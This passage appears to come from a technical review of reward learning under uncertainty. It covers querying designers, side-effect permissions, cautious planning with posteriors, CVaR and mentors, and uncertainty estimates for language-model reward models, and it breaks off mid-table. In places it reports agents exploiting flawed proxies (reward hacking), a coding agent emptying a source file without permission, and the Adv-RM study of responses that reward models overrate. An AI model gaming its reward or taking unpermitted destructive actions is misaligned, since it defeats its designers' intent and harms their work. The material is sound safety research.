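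If the robot wrongly classes a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and performs worse until the answers to its questions replace the lost information.

The researchers used a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen to compare the trajectories each method preferred after ten questions. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat, the standard method's trajectory still passed much closer to the cat than the new method's did.

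A second group of 12 people answered ten comparison questions for each of two tasks, with and without the repaired posterior, and with and without a sentence naming the neglected feature. The repaired posterior and the sentence each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and using both worked best. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, though people didn't significantly prefer any of the four versions.

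In both user studies, the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected. In the second, a simulated demonstrator also supplied the flawed demonstrations. The studies therefore test whether people give more useful answers when a robot correctly tells them what it needs to learn. The evidence that a robot can identify the neglected feature on its own comes only from simulations, not from real people's demonstrations.

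Explanations could also hurt performance. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with an explanation peaked after a few questions and then declined. In all four settings, the standard method ended up performing worse with explanations than without them. The simulated people followed the instruction literally and ignored everything else, so their answers showed how they felt about the bystander but not how much that should count against keeping the cup upright. With each answer, the weight on the named feature grew at the expense of the others. Real people may not follow the instruction so strictly, but one participant reported not knowing how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but leave open when to do so.

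People who answered comparison questions reported far less physical effort than those who had moved the arm by hand in the first study (3.8 versus 31.7). Their overall workload was also lower, but not significantly.

### Goals and side effects that nobody mentioned

A designer may also leave something out because she thinks it will happen anyway. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist has never heard of the metro and assumes that any route will cross the river and pass through the city centre. They may be looking forward to seeing both, but see no reason to say so. The planning system knows about the metro and sends them underground, where they see neither.

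Here the two sides have different beliefs about how the world works, and the system looks for unstated wishes where those beliefs differ. A *bottleneck* is a place that every route to the goal must pass through. For each map the tourist might have in mind, the system lists the bottlenecks and treats each as something the tourist may want. It works out which bottlenecks a single plan can include together. If one walking route passes through all of them, the system can follow it without asking. Otherwise it asks about individual places until either the remaining possibilities fit into one plan or the tourist has confirmed wanting a combination that no plan can achieve.

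Tulli and colleagues prove that the system should first ask about any places it can't visit at all. It would have to ask about those eventually, whereas other questions may turn out to be unnecessary. On four-by-four grids, the strategy needed 22–41% fewer questions than asking about every bottleneck. On eight-by-eight grids, in three of the four kinds of environment, it averaged 3.2 questions instead of 11.6, and in the fourth it saved none. These are averages over only three runs per configuration. The simulated users never made a mistake, and the researchers have not yet tested the method with people.

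An instruction can also leave out what should *not* happen. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), consider a robot that has to cross an office to turn off a switch. It knows it may change some features of the office, such as its own position, and must not change others. It doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move boxes or open certain doors, so it treats all of these as forbidden until the user gives permission. Under this rule, the coding agent in *VeriHarm-Bench* would have had to ask before emptying the source file.

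Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot first works out which permissions could matter. It plans as though everything were allowed, and finds that the quickest route crosses the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet forbidden, and finds a route that moves a box and opens a door, so those matter too. It keeps replanning until no new features appear. The robot doesn't ask about a box that isn't in the way of any of these routes.

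If the user will answer only a limited number of questions, the robot chooses the set $Q$ of features to ask about by minimising the greatest regret. Let $C$ be the features that the user would allow it to change, and $u(Q,C)$ the value of the best plan that changes only features in both sets. The maximum regret of asking about $Q$ is

$$MR(Q) = \max_{Q',\,C}\left[u(Q',C) - u(Q,C)\right]$$

where $Q'$ is any other set of the same size. Suppose crossing the carpet is worth 10, a route that needs both the box and the door is worth 8, one that needs only the door is worth 5, and a long detour that changes nothing is worth 2. With one question, the robot should ask about the carpet. At worst the carpet is forbidden and the door would have been allowed, which costs it 3 points. If it asked about the door, it could miss permission to cross the carpet and lose 8. With two questions, it should ask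 about the carpet and the door.

In 1,500 simulated offices, each with ten carpets, the method found the best questions much faster than exhaustive search. A simpler method that adds features one by one was often nearly as good, but it fell behind when there were many relevant features and few questions.

The robot in that study always had some permitted route to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same three researchers, covers the case where it has none, and looks for the fewest questions that will either find a permitted route or prove that there isn't one. In a small example, two routes both need permission for the same change, which the user would allow with probability 0.5. Each route also needs a further change of its own, which the user would allow with probability 0.6. Asking about the shared change first takes 1.7 questions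 on average, because a refusal rules out both routes at once. Asking first about the changes the user is more likely to allow takes 2.24.

These guarantees depend on the list of features. If the list omits the office cat, the robot won't ask about the cat and may frighten it. Both papers also assume that the user answers correctly and that permission for one change is not evidence about whether another is allowed.

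### When a question is worth its cost

Every question takes the designer's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for this from each question's information gain, and stop asking when even the best question has a negative value. They prove that this is the right time to stop if the aim is to maximize information minus the penalty. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports that the rule stopped at a nearly optimal point in simulations of four robot tasks. But someone has to decide how many bits of information a minute of Alice's time is worth, and information about lava matters more in some places than in others.

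For example, an error-free answer is equally informative in situations B and D. But if asking is as bad as losing one point, Rob should ask in B, where the answer saves 3.67 points, and go ahead without asking in D, where it saves only 0.33.

The amount of information a question provides is easily confused with its value. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), for example, the robot compares the burden of interrupting a person with its uncertainty about their goal, so it could interrupt them even if every plausible goal called for the same next step. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a question can't improve the decision in such a case, however great the uncertainty. *Value of Information* (2026) accordingly scores each question by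 its expected value of information, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and has the agent act once no question is worth asking.

But a robot that looks only one question ahead can miss questions that are useful only together. If the robot in the office could improve its route only by both moving the box and opening the door, permission to do only one would be useless, so it would ask neither question if it valued them separately.

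An assistant also has to weigh the burden of asking a question against the burden of being corrected later. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that does this. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, simulates how the user would answer a question or correct a mistake, and estimates how good each outcome would be. The assistant asks only if asking has a better expected result than acting at once, after subtracting the burden of questions and corrections.

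In tests with simulated users planning household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer they didn't like, it often found no advantage in asking first. That reasoning applies to a badly worded answer, which the user can reject with little harm, but not to a mistake that can't be undone, such as a robot driving into lava.

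Language models told only to reason about what to do next were worse at judging when a question would help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that these models generally asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased.

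## Acting cautiously when the reward is uncertain

Rob may reach the lava when Alice isn't there to answer a question. It then has to choose a route with the posterior it already has. The obvious rule is to take the route with the highest expected reward, but with a linear reward that rule ignores the uncertainty:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[w^\top\phi(\xi)\right] = \mathbb{E}_w[w]^\top\phi(\xi)$$

Only the average weights appear on the right-hand side, so a robot that maximises expected reward behaves exactly like one that is certain those averages are correct, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. Rob would drive the same way whether the candidate values for lava were −10, −2 and −1 or lava were known to be worth −4.33.

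In situation B, Rob can cross two cells of lava or nine of dirt. The table gives the reward for three ways of choosing.

| Way of choosing | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth −2 | Lava worth −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the average weights (cross the lava) | −20 | −4 | −2 | −8.67 |
| Prepare for the worst (take the dirt) | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Learn lava's value, then choose | −9 | −4 | −2 | −5 |

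Caution looks worthwhile here because it lowers Rob's average score by only a third of a point and rules out the loss of 20. But if lava is really worth −1, Rob gives up seven points and gains nothing in return. Learning lava's true value first is better than either using the average or taking the detour. If asking loses no points and the answer is correct, it raises the average score by 3.67 points for a robot that would otherwise use the average and by 4 for one that would otherwise take the detour, so a cautious robot has slightly more reason to ask.

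Caution makes no difference in situation D, where the average weights already favour the dirt.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and choose the trajectory that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\,\Big(\min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(\xi)\Big)$$

They also tried taking the minimum separately at each time step $t$, where $s_t$ is the state Rob is in:

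$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\,\sum_t\Big(\min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(s_t)\Big)$$

The second rule is more pessimistic. Suppose that lava is worth −10 and moss −1 under one candidate, and the values are swapped under another. A route that crosses one cell of each is worth −11 under both candidates, so the first rule scores it at −11. The second rule scores it at −20, a total that neither candidate gives.

Even so, the second rule did substantially better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because they had only a limited sample of the posterior. The first rule accounts for the full danger of a route only if a single sampled reward function penalises every bad terrain on it. With ten unfamiliar terrains, each with a one-in-three chance of taking its worst value, only about one sample in 59,000 would give all ten their worst values. A hundred samples would almost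 certainly include each terrain's worst value at least once, which is enough for the second rule. The second rule also gives every cell a fixed value, so an ordinary planner can use it.

### Why the worst case needs a reference point

The evidence doesn't determine the zero point of the reward, which a worst-case planner needs but a robot that maximises expected reward doesn't. Suppose an engineer subtracts two from the count of lava cells on every route in B. The lava route now has a count of zero and is worth 0 under every candidate. The dirt route has a count of −2, so it is worth +11, −5 or −7. Because its worst case is now −7, the planner switches from the dirt route to the lava route. The yard hasn't changed, and the lava route is still better by a third of a point under the average weights.

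In effect, the engineer has made the lava route the standard of comparison, so that leaving it looks like the gamble. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this happens generally with two actions. If one of them is fixed at zero, the planner will choose it unless the other is better under every sampled reward. They tried three reference points:

- **The starting state.** Every candidate gives this state a reward of zero. Rob then tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly about everything else.
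- **Behaviour in the training environment.** The reference is the average feature counts that Rob produced there by following the proxy, so Rob tends to look for a route that resembles familiar ones.
- **The other available trajectories.** From the reward under each candidate $w_i$, the planner subtracts

$$c_i = \log\int\exp\left(w_i^\top\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi$$

When one route is much better than the rest, $c_i$ is close to that route's reward. The planner then approximately minimises the maximum regret, the criterion Regan and Boutilier use. In B, the dirt scores at most 7 points less than the best route and the lava at most 11 less, so Rob takes the dirt.

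The second option, the training feature counts, performed best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which meant Rob could usually find a route like the ones it already knew. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For example, Rob could not find a familiar route in a building where every corridor has an unfamiliar floor.

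### The lava experiments

The test was a grid-world version of Alice's problem. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In two versions, Rob had features that identified the terrain directly. One had a separate lava feature, which never appeared in training, and the other had the two sensors from the earlier example of reward hacking.

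In the other two versions, Rob observed the terrain only through the 50 sensor readings described earlier and had no feature for lava. The designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and the proxy was either the linear function fitted to raw readings or the one based on a terrain classifier.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the fraction of runs in which Rob entered a lava cell. When the features identified the terrain, Rob reliably avoided lava by planning for the worst case under the posterior, but often drove into it when following the proxy literally. Where the two sensors disagreed, the cautious robot headed for the target that both recognised. Results were much the same with the proxy fitted to raw readings.

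The classifier version was much harder for both robots. On a map with several lava cells, the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one of them as the target, which made the literal robot steer towards it. The cautious robot also entered lava more often, because of the harder inference described earlier.

These results show that a robot can avoid a danger its designer forgot, even without a feature for it. But the measure counts only lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The robot also gave up fairly little by being cautious, since lava covered only one cell in twenty. The researchers chose their planning method by comparing the options on the first two versions, so the results on those versions may look better than they should.

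### What caution costs

The main objection to planning this way is that a robot can't tell unfamiliar dangers from unfamiliar opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. If every route to the target crosses something unfamiliar, the robot may not set out.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of how much farther a vehicle travels when it acts cautiously. A person drove a simulated off-road vehicle through part of a village, almost entirely on asphalt and with no mud in sight. The vehicle was then sent to destinations in places that had mud. One version used a single best estimate of the reward, and another used a posterior over 64 reward functions with a nearly uniform prior. The table gives averages over five runs.

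| Test | Share of route in mud, single estimate | Share of route in mud, posterior | Path length, single estimate | Path length, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 327 | 336 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 267 | 436 |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 465 | 455 |

In the second test, avoiding the mud made the path 63% longer. In the third it cost nothing.

The experiment gives less evidence about caution than its title suggests, because the cautious rule never took effect. The method gives a terrain the lowest possible weight only if the uncertainty about that weight is at least 99% of the maximum. For mud it was 98.1%, so the vehicle used the posterior average, −0.69, which happened to be lower than the −0.26 for grass. The single estimate had left mud at its starting value of zero, above grass, so this average was enough to correct the mistake. Ellis and colleagues report that with a threshold of 95%,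 mud and grass would both have received the lowest weight. The vehicle would then have had no reason to prefer grass, even though the driver's behaviour gave some evidence about grass and none about mud.

One reply to the objection is that doing nothing is often acceptable. Marklund and colleagues, in their March 2026 paper, describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company's staff can keep running the grid as before. This reply works only where there is a safe default. For example, a car that stops on a motorway because it doesn't recognise an object is still in danger.

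### Degrees of caution

Another reply is to be less cautious. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that planning only for the worst case leads to absurd behaviour, such as a car that never merges onto a busy highway. They also think the right amount of caution depends on the job. A car that detects a strange object should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuum cleaner that detects a strange floor pattern needn't be as cautious.

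Their method, BROIL, uses a measure from finance called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. For a level $\alpha$, it is the average result over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the posterior. With $\alpha = 0.95$, for example, a policy's CVaR is its average reward under the 5% of plausible rewards that are least favourable to it. Unlike the strict worst case, this doesn't depend on a single extreme sample. BROIL then blends it with the ordinary average:

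$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_w[\psi(\pi,w)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,w)]$$

Here $\psi(\pi,w)$ is the performance of policy $\pi$ under weights $w$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the average planner, and setting it to 0 gives one that accounts only for the weights in the posterior under which the policy performs badly.

For the same two cells of lava in B, the CVaR of crossing is −20 when $\alpha$ is two thirds. Rob will then accept a detour of up to 8 cells of dirt to avoid the lava if $\lambda = 1$, up to 14 if $\lambda = 0.5$, and up to 19 if $\lambda = 0$.

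The blend also helps with the pot of gold. Suppose an unfamiliar object has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −5, and ignoring it is worth 0. A worst-case planner ignores it. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, picking it up scores half of the expected value, 8.5, plus half of the worst-case value, −5. The total is 1.75, so Rob picks it up.

When the environment is finite and its workings are known, BROIL can find the best policy by linear programming. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. In one of their examples, a factory must decide when to replace ageing machine parts. Neglect is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this risk grows as the machine ages. The policy that maximized average reward never replaced anything. With $\lambda = 0$, the policy sometimes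 replaced parts in the middle stages of ageing and always did so in the last. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ greatly improved results in the bad cases while reducing expected reward only a little.

The other example shows that the reference point still matters. The robot saw one demonstration, in which somebody walked over white cells to an exit and avoided red ones. It then had to find its way from a corner that the demonstration hadn't covered, where the shortest path crossed red. When BROIL measured performance by total reward, even the most cautious setting took a short cut through a red cell. White cells probably had negative reward too, so a long walk over them was also a risk. When BROIL instead measured performance relative to the demonstrator, with the same posterior and the same $\alpha$, the most cautious setting avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had never touched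 it.

In this example, BROIL had a better average and a better CVaR than two earlier methods, one that planned for the worst case and one that ignored risk. However, Brown and colleagues scored all the methods with the posterior that BROIL had optimised for. The comparison therefore shows that the optimisation works, but not how BROIL performs when the posterior is wrong. They also acknowledge that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

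*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to continuous movement and to environments whose workings the robot has to learn by trial. The robot tries out its current policy and scores the resulting trajectories under every sampled reward. It then adjusts the policy to do better on average and, with extra weight, under the rewards where it is doing worst. This takes more computation than ordinary training but no extra trials. Javed and colleagues report that the extended method did better than other leading imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous, because it hedged between the plausible rewards instead of committing to one.

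### Being cautious while learning

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar never learns about what it avoids. If Rob always drives around lava, its posterior over lava's reward won't change, and it will keep taking detours. Rob can learn about lava by asking questions instead, so caution is more reasonable as a temporary measure than as a permanent one.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with asking the designer questions. The robot groups the environments it encounters into batches. For each batch, it chooses the question with the highest information gain, and the designer picks the best of five reward functions separately for each environment. Until the next update, the robot plans cautiously using its current posterior.

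In simulations on 12-by-12 grids, this method identified the intended reward exactly. With five environments in each batch, it needed 15 or 30 answers, depending on how the questions were spread over the batches. With ten environments in each batch, one question was enough, though the designer had to answer it ten times. The original active method of Mindermann and colleagues, which uses a single environment, came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. In another test, each new batch contained features absent from earlier ones, and the method needed about 40 answers. A program that knew the intended reward supplied all the answers, so the study doesn't show how well people would answer the questions.

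While the robot was uncertain about the reward function, the cautious planner earned much less reward than a planner that used the average weights. The gap closed abruptly at about the time the robot became nearly certain. In the test with new features, the variance of the cautious planner's reward was almost half that of the other planner's when uncertainty was high.

Liampas compared two rules. One uses the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from each cell's average reward. Subtracting the variance once gave the best combination of low regret and low variance, while subtracting it a hundred times was worse. Liampas also describes robots that stay in states they consider safe and ignore their goal, a problem known as *blindness to success*.

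The variance penalty can also score an outcome below the worst value anyone considers possible, which scoring by the worst case can't do. In Alice's example, a cell of lava has an average value of −4.33 and a variance of 16.2, so subtracting one times the variance gives a score of −20.6, about twice as bad as that worst value. Rob would walk across 41 cells of dirt to avoid two cells of lava, even though the lava could reduce its total by at most 20 points. Liampas notes an extreme version of this problem, in which a robot prefers a certain harm to an uncertain benefit.

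### Guarantees for agents that can ask for help

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study theoretically whether an agent can be cautious and still become useful. Their agent keeps a posterior over models of the world, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. The agent takes the most probable models until together they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It hands a decision over to a mentor when it estimates that the mentor would do sufficiently better than its own pessimistic plan.

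The choice of $\beta$ determines which dangers Rob takes into account. In Alice's example, say there is a 5% chance that lava is worth −10, and it is otherwise equally likely to be worth −2 or −1. Under the same rule, with $\beta = 0.9$, Rob would consider only −2 and −1 and would cross the lava in B. With $\beta = 0.96$, it would also consider −10 and would take the dirt.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it calls on the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for a suitable set of models and a high enough $\beta$, the agent will probably never cause a given kind of event unless the mentor has already caused one. The designer doesn't have to know how to describe the event, so the result would cover lava that Alice never thought about.

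The performance result, though, applies to the reward the agent receives. If that reward is Alice's proxy, Rob is guaranteed to match the mentor only as measured by the proxy. The proofs also assume that the true world is among the models, and a set of models large enough to ensure this makes the agent impossible to compute in practice.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a posterior. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over its lifetime. Ordinary learning theory only requires the average mistake to shrink, which is too weak here because an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was, and learns only by asking a mentor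 what to do.

They first show that, in general, any agent that doesn't keep asking for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. They then show that asking for help is enough if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, and if what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Under these conditions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks questions.

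The second condition is hard for Rob to meet. If Rob sees only the labels from Alice's terrain classifier, a lava cell and a dirt cell can look identical while requiring different actions, and nothing will prompt Rob to ask. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it offers little protection against a danger that the mentor would not have avoided.

### Limiting how hard the machine optimises

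Caution is also possible without either a posterior or a mentor. In the same March 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that pursues a flawed proxy but has to stay close to a baseline that uses no information about the world or the designer's wishes. The agent chooses a distribution $P$ over policies to maximise

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\left[\hat V(\pi)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

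where $\hat V(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $P$ is from the baseline $P_0$. The number $\eta$ sets the optimisation pressure. At zero, the agent simply follows the baseline, which is useless but harmless in the settings they have in mind. If $\eta$ is very large, the agent pursues the proxy with all its ability, which under their assumptions ends in catastrophe.

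An intermediate value of $\eta$ can be better than either extreme. By a theorem called Goldilocks' law, however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some positive $\eta$ for which the agent does better than the baseline, provided that the baseline policies are not all equally good. But the theorem doesn't give the designer a way to find that proxy and $\eta$, and the improvement could be very small.

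This kind of limit restricts the agent everywhere, even where the proxy is reliable. A posterior would let Rob drive normally over dirt and be careful only near the lava. Marklund and colleagues also consider the loss of useful ability a serious drawback, and suggest that an agent should keep updating its reward function by watching the designer's reactions and asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open the question of when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

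## Applying the method to language models

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models usually learn the proxy reward from people's judgements. People read a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give the chosen response a higher score, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. The reward model can fail in the same way as Alice's reward function, because it learned from one collection of responses and the language model writes different ones as it trains.

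### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person who reads prompt $x$ prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $r$ is the score. This is the exponential error model that Rob used for Alice's choices between two routes, with $\beta = 1$. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins 95% of the time. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the response the person preferred and $y^-$ is the other one. This loss is 0.31 if the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one.

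A posterior is easier to compute in one respect for language models than in inverse reward design, where the normalising constant required a plan for every proxy Alice could have written. When a person compares two finished responses, the constant has only two terms, one for each response, and neither requires planning.

Language reward models have too many weights for an exact posterior to be practical, since it would assign a probability to every combination of values the weights could take. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, mostly used a reward model with 417 million weights, which is small by current standards. For a model of that size, even a Gaussian approximation that recorded how each pair of weights varies together would need a table with about 170 quadrillion entries.

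### Substitutes for the posterior

The most common substitute is an *ensemble* of reward models, like ReQueST's four networks. The reward is the average of their scores, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of their scores, or ensemble disagreement. Gleave and Irving made each member from a copy of the same pre-trained language model, replaced its final layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a score, and then trained the whole network. They also varied the training data by counting each comparison twice for a random half of the members and leaving it out for the rest.

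Training many large networks takes a lot of computation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of these methods, includes a version that needs less, in which a single frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Twenty small networks, or *heads*, then each turn the embedding into a score. A penalty keeps every head close to its own random starting point, so the heads don't all become alike. Another version trains several small sets of extra weights inside the language model, and a third runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

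The *Laplace approximation* needs only one head. It finds the best weights and puts a Gaussian distribution around them, which is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit. For a linear head, with $z$ for a response's embedding and $d_i$ for the difference between the two embeddings in comparison $i$, the simplified version in *RewardUQ* calculates the uncertainty $u$ as

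$$u = \sqrt{z^\top \Lambda^{-1} z}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

where $\lambda$ sets how narrow the prior is. Suppose that embeddings have just two numbers and $\lambda = 1$. In 99 comparisons, the responses differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. A response with embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. Like Alice's weight on lava, the weight on the second number is exactly as uncertain as it was under the prior.

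But the embedding is fixed, so if the language model gives a good response and a bad one the same embedding, every possible head scores them equally, and the uncertainty is the same for both. Alice's terrain classifier caused a similar problem when it labelled lava as something familiar.

With any of these substitutes, a reward model can report an interval instead of a single score:

$$\big[\,r(x,y) - c\,u(x,y),\;\; r(x,y) + c\,u(x,y)\,\big]$$

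If three heads score a response at 1, 2 and 3, then $r$ is 2 and $u$ is 1. With $c = 2$, the interval runs from 0 to 4. *RewardUQ* counts a preference as *confident* when the intervals of the two responses don't overlap.

The zero point of the reward matters here too, because comparisons provide information only about differences between scores. Suppose one head scores two responses at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 1 and 0. Both heads score the first response one point higher, but each response has a standard deviation of 2.8, so the intervals overlap and the preference counts as unconfident. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty on $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$ during training, which pulls both heads towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5. According to the paper, practitioners often overlook this step.

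### Whether the uncertainty marks errors

The uncertainty is only useful if it is larger where the reward model is wrong. One way to test this is to use the uncertainty to choose which comparisons people label. In simulated robotics and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that choosing by ensemble disagreement saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks. Such savings would be valuable for language models. Gleave and Irving estimate that labeling 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person over four years of full-time work.

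One experiment tested this method on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human answer to the one judged most informative, until it had 4,096 answers. One selection rule chose the comparison whose predicted answer was closest to 50–50, another chose the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most, and a third picked a random member and chose the comparison it scored highest. None of the rules did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

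The coin-toss method failed because people's answers about some pairs of summaries are very noisy, and the method favored those pairs, much like the robot that learned nothing from the jail cell. Ensemble disagreement was supposed to avoid this by separating the reward model's uncertainty from differences between people's answers.

To find out why the ensemble's disagreement hadn't helped, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth, which let them measure the ensemble's error on each comparison exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranks the comparisons in exact order of error. Larger ensembles and larger networks improved it only modestly. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so summaries given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of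 the time. But calibration across many comparisons doesn't help much in finding the individual ones that the ensemble gets wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model. If so, a reward model needs to stay close to the pre-trained model to learn from few comparisons, but this leaves the members little room to disagree. They suggest pre-training several smaller language models separately, though they didn't test this. They also note that their setup may understate the value of choosing which summaries to compare, since the program could only pick from existing pairs, not generate more informative ones.

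Later results are more encouraging. *RewardUQ* reports that projects led by Melo, Dwaracherla and Das learned from fewer comparisons by choosing them according to uncertainty. These projects added several heads or a Laplace approximation to an existing language model, rather than retraining the whole network for each ensemble member. *RewardUQ* measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates directly, for reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, but did not repeat the projects' experiments.

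Its main measure combines accuracy with confidence. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and incorrect preferences, and $CT$ and $CF$ the numbers of these that are confident. The ranking score is

$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

Suppose a reward model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident about 400 of those but only 20 of its 200 mistakes. It scores 0.48 − 0.06, or 0.42. A model with the same accuracy that was confident about everything would score 0.95 − 0.56, or 0.40. Flagging nine in ten mistakes as uncertain therefore raises the score only slightly if half of the correct answers are flagged too. This may be reasonable for some purposes, but someone looking for edge cases would probably value the flags more highly.

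*RewardUQ* trained each method on three datasets with between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on a standard benchmark for reward models. The Laplace approximation had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the 20 heads on one of the datasets. Model size and the starting point mattered more than the choice of method. The ranking score improved less as models grew, partly because larger models were more often overconfident. Methods with a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. Methods that trained weights throughout the network did better when they started from a general-purpose language model.

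This advice is useful because most earlier projects started from a general-purpose model. But it doesn't remove Gleave and Irving's worry, because all 20 heads receive the same embedding. If the underlying model learned something false from the 26 million comparisons, the heads may well share the error and agree.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues use a reward model that predicts a range of ratings for each response instead of a single number. They adjust the width of the ranges on held-out data so that 90% of the actual ratings fall inside. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, the model's mean squared error was 0.38 on the half of the responses with the narrowest ranges. An ordinary ensemble had an error of 0.47 on the half it was most certain about, and a reward model with no estimate of uncertainty had an error of 1.48 on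 a random half.

These differences are large, but a range can be narrow either because the network has learned the response's value well or because responses of that type get consistent ratings. Consistent ratings reflect low aleatoric uncertainty, which gives little indication of what would happen with an unfamiliar response. The coverage guarantee also assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift during training could make the ranges unreliable.

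### Searching for responses that a reward model overrates

Extreme disagreement could be informative even if the correlation is weak over ordinary responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) searches for extreme disagreement with a method called Adv-RM. The method trains a language model to write responses that a target reward model scores above average but a comparison reward model scores very low. It keeps only the responses for which the gap between the two scores is unusually large.

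The targets were three of the best reward models available at the time. To check whether the responses were overrated, the researchers showed them in pairs to four people who didn't know which method had produced which response. The table gives the share of pairs in which the target had scored the worse response higher. The last column shows the result when the researchers simply trained a language model on the target's score for far too long.

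| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Training for too long, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
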